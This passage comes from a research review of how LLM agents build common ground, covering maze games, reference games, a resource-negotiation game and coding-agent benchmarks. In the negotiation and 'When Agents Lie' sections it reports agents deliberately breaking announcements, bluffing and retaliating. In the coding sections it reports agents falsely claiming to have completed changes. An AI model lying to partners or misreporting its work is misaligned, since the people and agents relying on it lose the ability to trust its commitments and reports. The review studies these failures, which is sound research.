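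A short procedure worked better. In each of two rounds, every agent had to share one or two facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the evidence before voting. GPT-4.1 groups reached 80 per cent on the same 18 tasks, and two Gemini models reached 73 and 74 per cent. The size of the gain probably depends on the choice of tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17 per cent on these 18 without the procedure but 55 per cent on all 65. Sending everything is also practical only when there is little to send. Agents that have each read thousands of files would have to choose what to send, and the evacuation task shows why that is difficult.

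### What the games leave open

Unlike real work, mazes, chess positions and invented emergencies have one correct answer and a small set of relevant facts. It is unclear whether grounding is harder or easier in real work. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in complex tasks. But software agents can often look at shared files or run a test, which would expose some misunderstandings that two agents solving a maze can detect only by talking.

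Mistakes in these games, such as taking a wrong step in a maze or choosing the wrong photograph, also have no serious consequences. The results therefore can't show whether the same agents would check more carefully before deleting a database, or whether they can tell which mistakes are serious.

Consulting a partner less often can be a sensible division of labour, but a game that forces agents to talk cannot test whether they know when talking is worthwhile. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models share control of a maze with a person, and either the model or the person could go to the target. The models that were good at mazes nearly always acted on their own when the person had no advantage, but involved the person in about 80 per cent of first decisions when the person had a shorter route.

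Each game also starts anew, so agents can't build on earlier agreements as they can in repeated negotiations. Most of the games involve only two agents, whereas records of failed group debates show what happens when several agents influence one another.

The largest uncertainty is how well these results describe the best current models. Most of the maze and HiddenBench results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the newer models in the other games, such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are no longer the strongest. GPT-5 almost closed the gap in small mazes, so a newer model might do well there without getting better at noticing that a partner means something else. Harder versions would need misunderstandings that ordinary checks don't catch, for example by using a start and goal that look the same under both coordinate systems.

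## Whether agents build on earlier exchanges and keep their agreements

People who work together repeatedly need to say less each time, because they can rely on what they have already settled. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, measured this with eight pairs of students. A screen separated the students in each pair, and each student had an identical set of 12 cards showing abstract figures built from simple shapes. One student, the director, described the figures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, arranged her cards in that order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

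One director first gave a long description of a person ice skating with two arms out in front. In the second round he tried "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and by the fourth he said "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, while the number of turns fell from 3.7 to about one. The error rate was only 2 per cent.

The matchers did part of this work. They asked for a fuller description of 36 per cent of the figures in the first round, but only 3 per cent in the last. By then, 84 per cent of exchanges were little more than a name from the director and an "okay" from the matcher, up from 18 per cent in the first round. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), a study of 151 pairs, found that people shortened their descriptions specifically for figures they had already discussed, so fatigue doesn't explain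 the change.

When partners settle on a name for something, they form what psychologists call a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to see that thing in a particular way. They should then identify it reliably, reusing their earlier wording, usually in a shorter form.

### Whether models settle on shared names

Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, looked for these signs in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Pairs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents each played 50 games of PhotoBook, in which each player sees three photographs and has to work out which ones the other player also has. The photographs reappear in later rounds. Human pairs scored 16.6 out of 18 on average, using about 340 words in 74 turns. GPT-4.1, the best of the models, scored 15.0, using 800 words in 15 turns. Over three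 rounds, people's scores rose while their conversations got shorter, but GPT-4.1's and Claude's scores fell.

GPT-4.1's score is also an inflated measure of how well its agents understood each other. In 56 of the 150 rounds, the two players happened to have the same correct answers, so a player could score well by copying its partner's guesses. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.1 points more (out of 6) in those rounds than in the others, while human pairs scored less than 0.1 more. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, this gap shrank to 0.26 points.

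Two later studies of stronger models reached opposite conclusions. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used ten abstract figures much like those from 1986. Partners took turns writing a single description, and after each guess both learned the correct figure. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 12 pictures of baskets. One partner gave all the descriptions, and the two could chat freely.

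| Pairs | Accuracy, first to last round (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| People, figures | 81 to 93 | 20 words per description, falling to 6 |
| GPT-5, figures | 56 to 99 | 58 words per description, falling to 56 |
| People, baskets | 80 to over 90 | Fell steadily |
| GPT-5.2, baskets | 92 to 77 | About three times the human length at first, with no fall |

The GPT-5 pairs formed conventions, except that their descriptions stayed long. Their first descriptions often failed, but within a few rounds they were reusing the same words and almost never making mistakes. The GPT-5.2 pairs also reused their words, but this helped them little. In later rounds the director sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or added new details to a description that had already worked. Human matchers mostly replied "done" or "got it", while GPT-5.2 matchers repeated phrases such as "the tall open cylindrical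 hamper-style basket with two small loop handles". They still sometimes chose the wrong basket, even after a question and a correction.

Follow-up tests by Zeng and colleagues suggest that their conclusion that GPT-5.2 showed no hint of an ability to build common ground is too strong. They had turned off the model's reasoning to get quick replies. With reasoning on, accuracy stayed between 83 and 100 per cent and did not decline steadily, although they ran each setting only once or twice. Pairs that start above 90 per cent also have little room to improve. In the other study, GPT-5 ran with some reasoning, and feedback after every guess may have kept mistakes from carrying over.

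Description length is a poor test of whether models build on earlier exchanges. People shorten descriptions because speaking takes effort, but a model can repeat 58 words as easily as six. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) summarises an older experiment in which models understood shortened descriptions nearly as well as people did but struggled to shorten their own. Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and to write less as the game went on. Pairs of GPT-5 agents arrived at names such as "leaping dancer" and remained highly accurate. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until it worked for such pairs, so the result shows what the model can do with tailored instructions, not what it does by default.

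With the same prompt, pairs of one person and one GPT-5 agent were still much less accurate than human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can agree on names. Two copies of one model already see them similarly, but agents from different developers may not. In the basket game, GPT-5.2 paired with Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 8 and 63 per cent in each round, though again in only one or two runs per arrangement.

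Larger groups can also settle on a name. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that most of the 12 language models it tested did so at least twice as fast as a standard mathematical model of naming, but two formed no convention. An established convention could also be overturned. In one population of 24 agents, six that insisted on a different name converted all the others within 162 interactions.

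### A negotiation with a known best result

Agreements about who gets what are harder to keep than agreements about what to call a basket, because one side may gain by breaking them. Yiheng Yao, Chelsea Zou and Robert Hawkins tested whether agents can reach and keep such agreements in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*.

Two agents buy from a shared supply of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has a budget of 18 and may buy at most two materials in a round. Wood costs 1, stone 1.5 and gold 3. Each agent also has three private projects that turn materials into points. The agents send up to five messages each, then submit their purchases. If their combined requests for any material exceed the supply, both score zero. Each then sees what the other bought, but not how many points the other earned. They play four rounds, and each agent is told to maximise its own total.

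The researchers varied how far the agents' interests conflict. Let *V₁* and *V₂* be the most that each agent could earn with the whole supply to itself, and *M* the most that the two could earn together. The compatibility ratio is

*M/C*, where *C* = *V₁* + *V₂*.

At a ratio of 1, both agents can get their best result at the same time, while at about 0.5, one agent's best result leaves almost nothing for the other.

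In one scenario, the first agent earns 9 points for every 3 stone. The second earns 9 points for every 3 stone and 1 wood, or 4 points for every 2 stone. The first can also earn 1 point for 2 gold and 1 wood, and the second can earn 1 point for 3 gold. The first agent's remaining project is never worth running. Alone, each would buy 9 stone and earn 27 points, so *C* is 54. But there are only 10 stone, and the best joint total is 29, which makes the ratio 29/54, or 0.54.

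| Purchases | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First buys 9 stone; second buys 6 gold | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| First buys 4 gold and 2 wood; second buys 9 stone and 3 wood | 2 | 27 | 29 |
| First buys 6 stone; second buys 4 stone and 1 wood | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| First buys 5 stone; second buys 5 stone and 1 wood | 9 | 13 | 22 |

The best total requires one agent to settle for 2 points. By taking turns, each agent would earn 29 points over two rounds. If they split the stone equally both times, they would earn only 18 and 26.

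Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played in all six pairings. The ratio was about 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The partner's memory either continued or restarted each round, and the projects either stayed the same or changed. The models played ten games for each combination of pairing and conditions, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

### What talking and full information fix

Three comparisons help locate the problem. The first is a solo baseline. Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that every model had solved alone, in one attempt, while seeing both agents' projects. The agents could therefore do the arithmetic, although one success doesn't guarantee success every time. The solo agent also looked for the best joint result, whereas each agent in a pair pursued its own interests.

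Pairs of agents earned more when they could exchange messages. When their interests conflicted strongly, messages raised their earnings from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent of the best joint total. Messages also helped when their interests were fully compatible, raising the figure from 56.8 to 87.2 per cent, because there can be several good plans and the agents still have to choose the same one.

The researchers then ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which each agent received the full list of the other's projects before the agents talked. The results below apply only to that pair, and all figures are percentages.

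| Measure | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which demand exceeded supply | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Share of the best joint total earned | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| Rounds reaching the best joint total | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| Rounds with an equal split that fell short | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Rounds with incompatible beliefs about the task | 37.5 | 1.0 |
| Correctable rounds in which the pair repeated its purchases | 23.1 | 46.7 |
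| Rounds in which an agent abandoned an agreement | 14.8 | 13.8 |

Revealing the projects almost eliminated incompatible beliefs. Some of these beliefs had arisen because the agents, like the two Grok 3 agents in the maze, used the same labels for different things. Both agents had projects named project_a, project_b and project_c, and their instructions said that the other party's projects were different. Yet in one game, when an agent said that its project_c needed stone, its partner replied that project_c needed gold, and each treated its own description as correct for both of them.

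But the pairs did not reach the best total more often, and they went back on agreements about as often as before, so missing information explains only some of the failures. In a smaller trial with Qwen and Sonnet, telling the agents to begin by sharing their projects raised the proportion of rounds with the best total from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent, but telling them to reason about the other party's goals lowered it to 16.3 per cent.

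### How memory helps and traps

Two of the four kinds of failure that Yao and colleagues describe concern memory. One is a lack of shared history. When one agent's memory was reset each round, Qwen pairs reached the best total 7.7 percentage points less often, and GPT-5 mini pairs 6.3 points less often. Sonnet pairs did slightly better with resets. They also used more of their available messages, so they may have depended less on what they had settled earlier.

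The other is anchoring, in which agents stick to an early plan that they could improve. In 339 rounds, pairs stayed within the supply but fell short of the best total, and then had another chance with the same projects. They repeated exactly the same purchases after 29 per cent of these rounds, compared with 0.6 per cent of rounds in which they had asked for too much. Agents learn from the game when they have asked for too much, but not when a moderately good result could have been better.

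Pairs with continuous memory repeated a poor plan 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when one agent's memory restarted. The difference was clearest for Qwen. When their interests were fully compatible, Qwen pairs repeated poor plans in 31 of 51 cases with continuous memory and in 5 of 24 with restarts. They also reached the best total more often with restarts. An agent that has forgotten the old plan has to negotiate again, and sometimes the new plan is better.

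Anchoring doubled when the researchers revealed the projects, perhaps because the agents settled on a plan sooner and had less reason to discuss it again. However, the comparison is limited because it counts only rounds that fell short, and revealing the projects changed which rounds those were.

A third failure is the equal split, such as 5 stone each, which lost the agents 7 points in the scenario above. Agents divided a resource equally in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and about half of these splits fell short of the best total. Revealing the projects made the loss obvious, and equal splits became rare. Agents also hardly ever took turns receiving the higher reward. The agent with the higher reward changed every round in only 2.2 per cent of games where the projects stayed the same.

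Mixed pairs sometimes did better than pairs of the same model. When conflict was strong, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 per cent of the best total, compared with 63.7 per cent for pairs of Sonnet and 68.2 per cent for pairs of GPT-5 mini. In the basket game, by contrast, mixed pairs did badly. Similar habits probably help when two agents have to describe something in the same way, but they may hurt when both reach for the same stone.

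### An agent that breaks its own proposal

The fourth failure is abandoning an agreement, as happened in one game of the scenario above. Qwen, the first agent, proposed to take 6 stone and 2 or 3 gold, leaving 4 stone and the wood for Sonnet, the second agent. Sonnet considered asking for more stone but accepted. It repeated both sides of the deal, checked that the stone added up to 10, and submitted its purchase.

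Qwen then learned that Sonnet had already submitted. In its private reasoning, Qwen calculated that 10 stone would let it run its best project three times for 27 points. It noted that Sonnet was buying wood and stone, and concluded that it could take all 10 stone while Sonnet "can still get their wood + stone". It announced this plan and told Sonnet to use the remaining stone, although none would be left. Together they asked for 14 stone when only 10 were available, and both scored zero. Under the agreement, Qwen would have earned 18 points and Sonnet 9.

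Sonnet had done nearly everything that grounding theory recommends. Its confirmation repeated the quantities, and the arithmetic was right. The agreement failed later, when Qwen planned its purchase without treating Sonnet's 4 stone as a limit. Yao and colleagues call this a failure of referential binding, meaning that the agent did not connect the resource to its earlier commitment.

In a similar case, which they call "proposer amnesia", an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood, and its partner, GPT-5 mini, accepted the remaining 8 stone and 2 wood. The agent then bought 2 stone and all 10 wood. In its reasoning, the agent recalled that the partner would take five to eight stone "as discussed" but forgot the partner's wood, so "amnesia" is not quite right.

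### Misunderstanding or deliberate defection

An agent might also break an agreement on purpose because it expects to gain. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to separate this kind of rational defection from failures of grounding. The distinction matters to anyone who delegates work to agents, because better checks of understanding would not stop an agent that understands an agreement and deliberately breaks it.

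Some of the evidence counts against defection as the explanation for broken deals. When an agreement uses up the whole supply of a material, an agent that takes more than its share gets nothing unless its partner takes less. Qwen could not expect Sonnet to take less, because Sonnet had already submitted. Failures also persisted when agents had fully compatible interests and so little to gain by cheating. Same-model pairs still missed the best total in about 30 per cent of these rounds, and anchoring was most common here, at 46 per cent. Agreeableness alone also does not seem enough to explain broken deals, since the Gemini agents in the chess game judged their partners' suggestions selectively.

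In one game, an agent wrote privately that its partner had lied about what it would buy and couldn't be trusted. The agent then told the partner that it was leaning towards fibre, but bought mostly silicon. This looks more like retaliation or bluffing than forgetting. The researchers may have encouraged such behaviour, because the sample reply in the agents' instructions includes the private thought "I should bluff".

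When agents' interests conflict, falling short of the best joint total is also weak evidence that they misunderstood each other. The split that Qwen and Sonnet agreed on would have earned 27 of the possible 29 points, but would still have counted as a failure. To reach 29, one of them would have had to accept 2 points. An agent told to maximise its own score has good reason to refuse that, unless it trusts its partner to return the favour.

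The counts of abandoned agreements rely on imperfect labels and a broad definition. Language models assigned the labels, and the researchers compared them with human labels for 40 rounds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labels match no more often than chance and 1 when they match perfectly. Kappa was 0.63 for abandoned agreements, 0.53 for incompatible beliefs and only 0.30 for recovery from a misunderstanding. The definition treats a strong hint such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as an agreement, even if the partner never replied.

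The label for an abandoned agreement appeared in 17 per cent of all rounds and in 42 per cent of those where demand exceeded supply. But demand stayed within supply in most rounds, so about three-fifths of the abandoned agreements did not make the agents fail the round. Some of these may have been profitable defections, and others harmless changes of plan.

In other games, agents clearly do plan to break their word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents write a private plan, announce an action to the others and then choose what to do, over ten rounds. In the diner's dilemma, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal while the others order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 97 per cent of the time in this game, and it had nearly always planned to do so. But in a game that rewarded matching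 the others' effort, GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 15 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. A model's honesty in one game is therefore a poor guide to its honesty in another.

Even these results involve a failure of common ground, because Llama 4 Maverick acted as if announcements were commitments, while the other two models acted as if announcements were not binding. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round on average, compared with 2.62 for each Claude agent, and the gap did not close over ten rounds. GPT-5.2 and Claude learned how to interpret each other's announcements, although neither became more cooperative. Both began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one, but within a few rounds both were truthfully announcing the expensive meal.

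A broken promise can have other causes too. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a Claude agent that used "cooperation" to mean both players choosing option A, although A was the option that betrayed the other player. An observer who saw only its promise to cooperate and its choice of A would have called it a liar. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent lacks the ability to keep. Agents writing code together also break commitments, and the broken promise alone doesn't reveal the cause there either.

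### What a cleaner test would need

The simplest improvement would be to reward both agents with the joint total. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that economic theory predicts cheap talk will be informative when the parties' interests are sufficiently aligned. With identical rewards, neither agent could gain while its partner lost, so the remaining broken agreements would come from misunderstanding, forgetting or bad planning. Running the same scenarios with separate rewards would show how many more agreements agents break when they can gain by doing so.

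Researchers would also need to know what each agent believed just before it bought anything. They could ask it what the two had agreed and what it expected its partner to buy. The question might remind the agent of the agreement and change its behaviour, but researchers can avoid this by copying the agent with its whole conversation and questioning only the copy. The answers would separate several cases:

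- If the two agents' copies describe different agreements, the agents misunderstood each other.
- If a copy recalls the agreement correctly and expects the partner to keep it, but the original makes a purchase that guarantees zero, the agent failed to apply what it knew.
- If a copy recalls the agreement correctly and the original breaks it in a way that should pay, the agent probably defected.

The private plans that Shi and colleagues collected serve a similar purpose, but the researchers warn that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. Answers from a copy have the same limitation. A further condition could therefore show each agent the agreed quantities when it makes a purchase. If the agents then kept their agreements, forgetting would be the most likely reason why they broke them without the reminder, and this conclusion would not depend on what the agents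 say about themselves. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) isolates the willingness to break a promise differently, by assigning promises to the models instead of letting them write their own.

Future tests with this game should also give projects different names, remove the mention of bluffing from the sample reply, have people label many more than 40 rounds, and include human pairs. Yao and colleagues tested no human pairs, so it is unknown how often two people in the same game would repeat a mediocre split, or agree on 6 stone and then take 10.

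## Coding agents working on the same repository

Shared programming is a practical test of common ground because researchers can check whether code that two agents wrote separately works together. It is also closer to real work than mazes and invented markets. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a repository (a project's collection of code), and each has to add a different feature. Each agent sees only its own feature description and works in its own copy of the code, so neither can see what the other is writing. They can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's next prompt.

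When both agents have finished, the researchers merge their changes and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes them all. Every task can be solved, because the researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features and checked that it passed. But in 77 per cent of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other will often write conflicting code.

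### What agents lose by working in pairs

The solo baseline is one agent that implements both features. The researchers' counts of successful tasks give these percentages:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 | 45 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 | 5 | 27 |

The published summaries differ somewhat from these counts. Khatua and colleagues write that pairs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on only 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half their rate when working alone. Their abstract gives an average drop of 30 per cent, but across all five models successes fell from 1,039 to 558, a drop of 46 per cent. When they weighted each difficulty level equally, the drop was 41 per cent. In the version for the COLM conference in October 2026, they changed the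 abstract to "at least 30%", which fits all these figures.

Two results in the later version make it unlikely that the pairs failed just because the coding was hard or the work was divided. Even on tasks where each agent could implement its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three out of ten.

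On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell as agents were added, from 68.6 per cent with two to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some fall is unavoidable if every extra agent brings another feature that has to work. If each feature had the same independent chance of success as in the two-agent runs, the rate would be about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The actual fall was steeper, but these tasks came from only three groups of features and were much easier than average.

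### Fewer conflicts but no more successes

Agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages. For four of the five models, messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, in which two sets of changes affect the same passage and the software can't combine them automatically. But messages didn't significantly increase any model's success rate.

The way the researchers merged the code partly explains this result. With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent. When that merge failed, the researchers tried keeping both agents' changes, then used a small model to resolve any remaining conflicts. After these steps, GPT-5 succeeded on 27.9 per cent of tasks whether or not the agents had exchanged messages. Messages raised Claude's rate from 12.3 to 16.7 per cent with an ordinary merge, but after the extra steps its rate was 25.9 per cent with messages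 and 27.3 per cent without. The messages therefore mostly prevented conflicts that software could fix anyway, though they would have helped a team without such software.

Many of the messages were also poor. A judge model detected repetition in 37 per cent of Claude agents' conversations and direct questions without a proper answer in 21 per cent of MiniMax agents' conversations. GPT-5 agents repeated themselves in only 5 per cent of conversations but performed barely better than Claude agents, so repetition can't be the main reason for failure.

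Agents asked more questions relative to plans in runs with merge conflicts, sending 1.31 plans per question, compared with 2.04 in runs without conflicts. This correlation doesn't show that asking is useless or harmful. When features overlap heavily, agents have more to ask about and more chances to conflict. Agents may also ask questions to resolve a conflict they have already found, as when one wrote "Which approach would you prefer?" And a question can't help if the partner ignores it. To find out whether questions help, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without them, and measure success as well as conflicts.

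### Agreeing where to edit and what the code should do

Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination (agreement on which lines each agent will edit) from semantic coordination (agreement on what the code should do). Their main example comes from Jinja, a Python library for producing text from templates. Its groupby filter sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add a case_sensitive setting, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups. The other had to add a setting for listing the groups in reverse order. Both settings belong in the same function definition.

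The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about files, line numbers and who would edit first. The first agent said case_sensitive should be off by default, to match the library's sort filter. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent added both settings to its own copy, then reported a definition that included "case_sensitive=True". This definition turned the setting on by default, and the task failed.

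The researchers' conclusion that the agents never discussed the default value is a little too strong. The second agent's report showed how it had understood the setting, so the first agent had all the evidence it needed to correct the second, but it didn't object.

The agents' instructions probably contributed to their focus on where to edit. The agents were told to prevent any merge conflicts, specify exact line numbers and "coordinate line-by-line", but not to agree on names, default values or behaviour. The researchers had developed these instructions by addressing failures in earlier runs, many of which involved overlapping edits. People may also neglect what the code should do when their instructions are all about where to edit, so it would be useful to test the same agents with instructions to agree on behaviour first.

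Coding agents can agree completely on where each will edit and still write changes that fail when combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a service that reads prices from a database. One agent adds a cache, which stores prices for quick access, and makes the existing update function clear a price from the cache when it changes. Another agent, unaware of the cache, adds a function that updates many prices at once, but only in the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without conflict. After the merge, a customer sees a price of 100 when the price in the database is 80, because the new function didn't clear the old price from the cache.

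To test this kind of failure, Xia and colleagues changed 12 functions in Django, a widely used web framework, and had GPT-5.5 write code that used them. When GPT-5.5 had no information about the change, the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. A short, accurate message about the change prevented the failure in 82 per cent of runs. The researchers generated this message from the finished change, so the result shows how much a good message can help but doesn't show whether an agent would have sent one in time.

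### Three reasons why pairs fail

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes.

They attributed 42 per cent to expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it weren't doing it. In one run, an agent announced that it would insert a registry of filters into a file. Its partner was evidently aware of the registry, because it replied that its own function would call "your get_global_filters()". But it then wrote its code as if the registry would not exist, and the merge failed.

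Another 32 per cent were failures of commitment, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent wrote "I will add bypass check at lines 100–104" and later reported that it had finished, but the bypass code was missing from the merged version.

The remaining 26 per cent were failures of communication. In the earlier example, one agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?", its partner never replied, and both continued on assumptions that might have been incompatible.

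The order of the three causes is uncertain because the counts are small. Of the 50 runs, 42 per cent is 21 runs and 26 per cent is 13. Categorizing a run also requires judging what an agent expected, and a transcript isn't enough to establish that. In the filter example, the agent may have forgotten the registry, or remembered it and misjudged how the two changes would merge.

Expectation failures often led to duplicated work, the most common visible problem in the failed runs. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent that warned its partner "WAIT Agent B!" because adding the same section twice would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The partner's version of that part was wrong, but it replaced the correct one in the merged code, and the tests failed. Hao Zhu, one of the researchers,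 had expected English-speaking agents to coordinate more closely, but found that their fluency often hid failures. The partner's reply, for example, looks cooperative because it repeats everything the first agent had mentioned.

### Claims that a partner cannot check

A false report of completed work is more dangerous than no report. In another run, an agent promised to add two parameters to a function and later reported that it had added "BOTH parameters". The merged code contained only one, so the program crashed when something used the other. Once a partner accepts such a report, both agents treat the missing parameter as part of the code and each assumes the other does too, so their common ground rests on a false assumption.

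Ordinary grounding acts would not reveal the error, because they test whether the two agents understand a message in the same way, and here they did. The partner could repeat the report, paraphrase it, or ask whether the parameter was really there, and the first agent would presumably say yes. The partner needed evidence from the code itself, such as the new function definition, the changed lines, or a test of the merged version.

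Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this worse. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent in a separate workspace has to rely on its partner's word. If it can't find a reported change in its own copy, it may conclude that the change doesn't exist. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't easily fit the cases in which agents believed false reports.

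Successful pairs made more specific agreements, of three kinds:

- They divided roles. In one run, an agent took on support for editing several files and asked its partner to stay out of the underlying editor code. The partner confirmed that it would, and said where it would work instead.
- They divided the code. One agent claimed lines 68 to 84 of a file, and the other promised to insert its own code only after line 84.
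- They negotiated. One agent offered two complete plans, each stating who would add which piece, and its partner chose the first.

In each case, the partner replied with more than "Confirmed", so the reply would probably have revealed a misunderstanding. But these patterns were rare, and the researchers don't report how often pairs that used them still failed. Dividing the code by line also doesn't settle questions of meaning, as the groupby case shows.

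### Results from newer models

The closest test with newer models is ParallACT, a set of 155 tasks that Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. Its agents work for different developers and may not know about each other. In the 85 contradictory tasks, the two requests seem to require incompatible changes to the same code, although a joint solution exists. In the 70 complementary tasks, the agents have to agree on a shared interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The table gives its success rates in per cent, with a range where the researchers tried several ways of exchanging messages.

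| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents, aware of each other but unable to talk | 26 | 60 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20–32 | 63–77 |
| Two agents with messages and each other's requests | 56 | 83 |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54 | 77 |

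The largest drop, from 62 to 16 per cent, occurred when agents had no way to coordinate, so it doesn't measure their ability to communicate. More relevantly, messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Six combinations of coding software and open models gave similar results. The researchers chose tasks that simple merging could not solve, so these scores aren't comparable with CooperBench's.

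Opus 4.8 agents discussed the disputed code in 88 per cent of contradictory runs and reached a concrete agreement in 59 per cent. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21 to 23 per cent before making their first edit. Agents in ParallACT had to check for messages themselves, and they mostly did so at the start and end of their work. An agent that announces a plan and starts coding before anyone has read the plan has completed only the presentation phase of a contribution.

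Agents also failed when they tried to keep their agreements. Some pairs agreed on a correct joint design, but one agent then caused a merge conflict by reordering lines or changing the style of quotation marks. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other. In 53 per cent of the failures on complementary tasks, the code merged cleanly but broke because the agents had used different names, function definitions or data formats. These failures to agree on meaning persisted in a model much newer than those in CooperBench.

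Giving each agent its partner's request helped far more than messages alone and brought Opus 4.8 close to its solo score. Agents could have achieved much of this themselves by pasting their requests into their first message. But agents in this condition also had instructions to solve both problems together, and in 15 per cent of conversations one agent did all the work while the other withdrew. Some of the gain may therefore come from one agent working alone.

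Agents can also misunderstand a partner's work when they can see the code. When agents worked one after the other, the second agent could read the first agent's changes. It overwrote its partner's work in 15 per cent of handoffs, and in 30 per cent when it could also see a history of who had made each change. The history didn't include the reasons for the changes, and transcripts suggest that the second agent compared the changes with its own request and treated them as failed attempts at it. Without the history, agents sometimes took the same code to be an existing part of the program and built on it.

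Better coding ability may not fix these problems. *AsynCodeBench* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the parts of a program written by different agents fitted together. When one agent did the whole task, the share of working connections between parts rose from 37 per cent with Qwen3.6-27B to 77 per cent with Qwen3.8-27B. In teams with a manager agent that could repair the combined code, it rose only from 63 to 65 per cent. Six of the ten models passed more tests in their best team arrangement than alone, but test scores can hide poor coordination. In one arrangement, 32 of 190 results passed at least 80 per cent of the tests with fewer than half of the connections working.

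In a task without code, agents also agreed more often without always earning more. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents trade shapes to complete orders, and instructed some of them to maintain common ground as Clark's theory describes. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents accepted 67 per cent of proposed trades, compared with 37 per cent without them, and their average earnings rose from 285 to 305. When the agents could no longer see each other's progress, the instructions still raised acceptance, from 56 to 65 per cent, but earnings fell from 335 to 258. These differences may be due to chance. The rates of completed orders are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had a single group of six agents.

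### How often agents' changes clash

CooperBench and ParallACT consist of tasks that need coordination, so they can't show how often agents run into coordination problems in ordinary programming. Xia and colleagues looked for natural cases in 417 pairs of related changes that human developers had made to Django. They had models write the two changes in each pair separately and counted only failures that appeared when the changes were combined. They found such a failure in only one of 834 runs. Their initial count was much higher, but nearly all of those failures disappeared when they removed the agents' edits to the tests and ran the same tests on each change alone.

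That result probably understates the problem. The descriptions came from changes that Django's developers had already reviewed and accepted, and the researchers had excluded pairs whose original versions conflicted, so people may already have settled most of the disagreements that the agents would otherwise have faced. A better estimate would need records of agents working in parallel on unfinished code that nobody has reviewed or repaired.

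## What records of failed multi-agent runs show

Researchers can also work backwards from failed runs. They collect each run's trace, a full transcript of every message and tool call. They read a sample of traces, note what went wrong, and sort their notes into a list of labels, or taxonomy. Then they apply the labels to many more traces, usually with a language model doing most of the reading, and count how often each label occurs.

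Labelling takes judgement, so at least two people label some of the same traces separately. Researchers usually measure the agreement with Cohen's kappa, as Yao and colleagues did for their negotiation game:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*)

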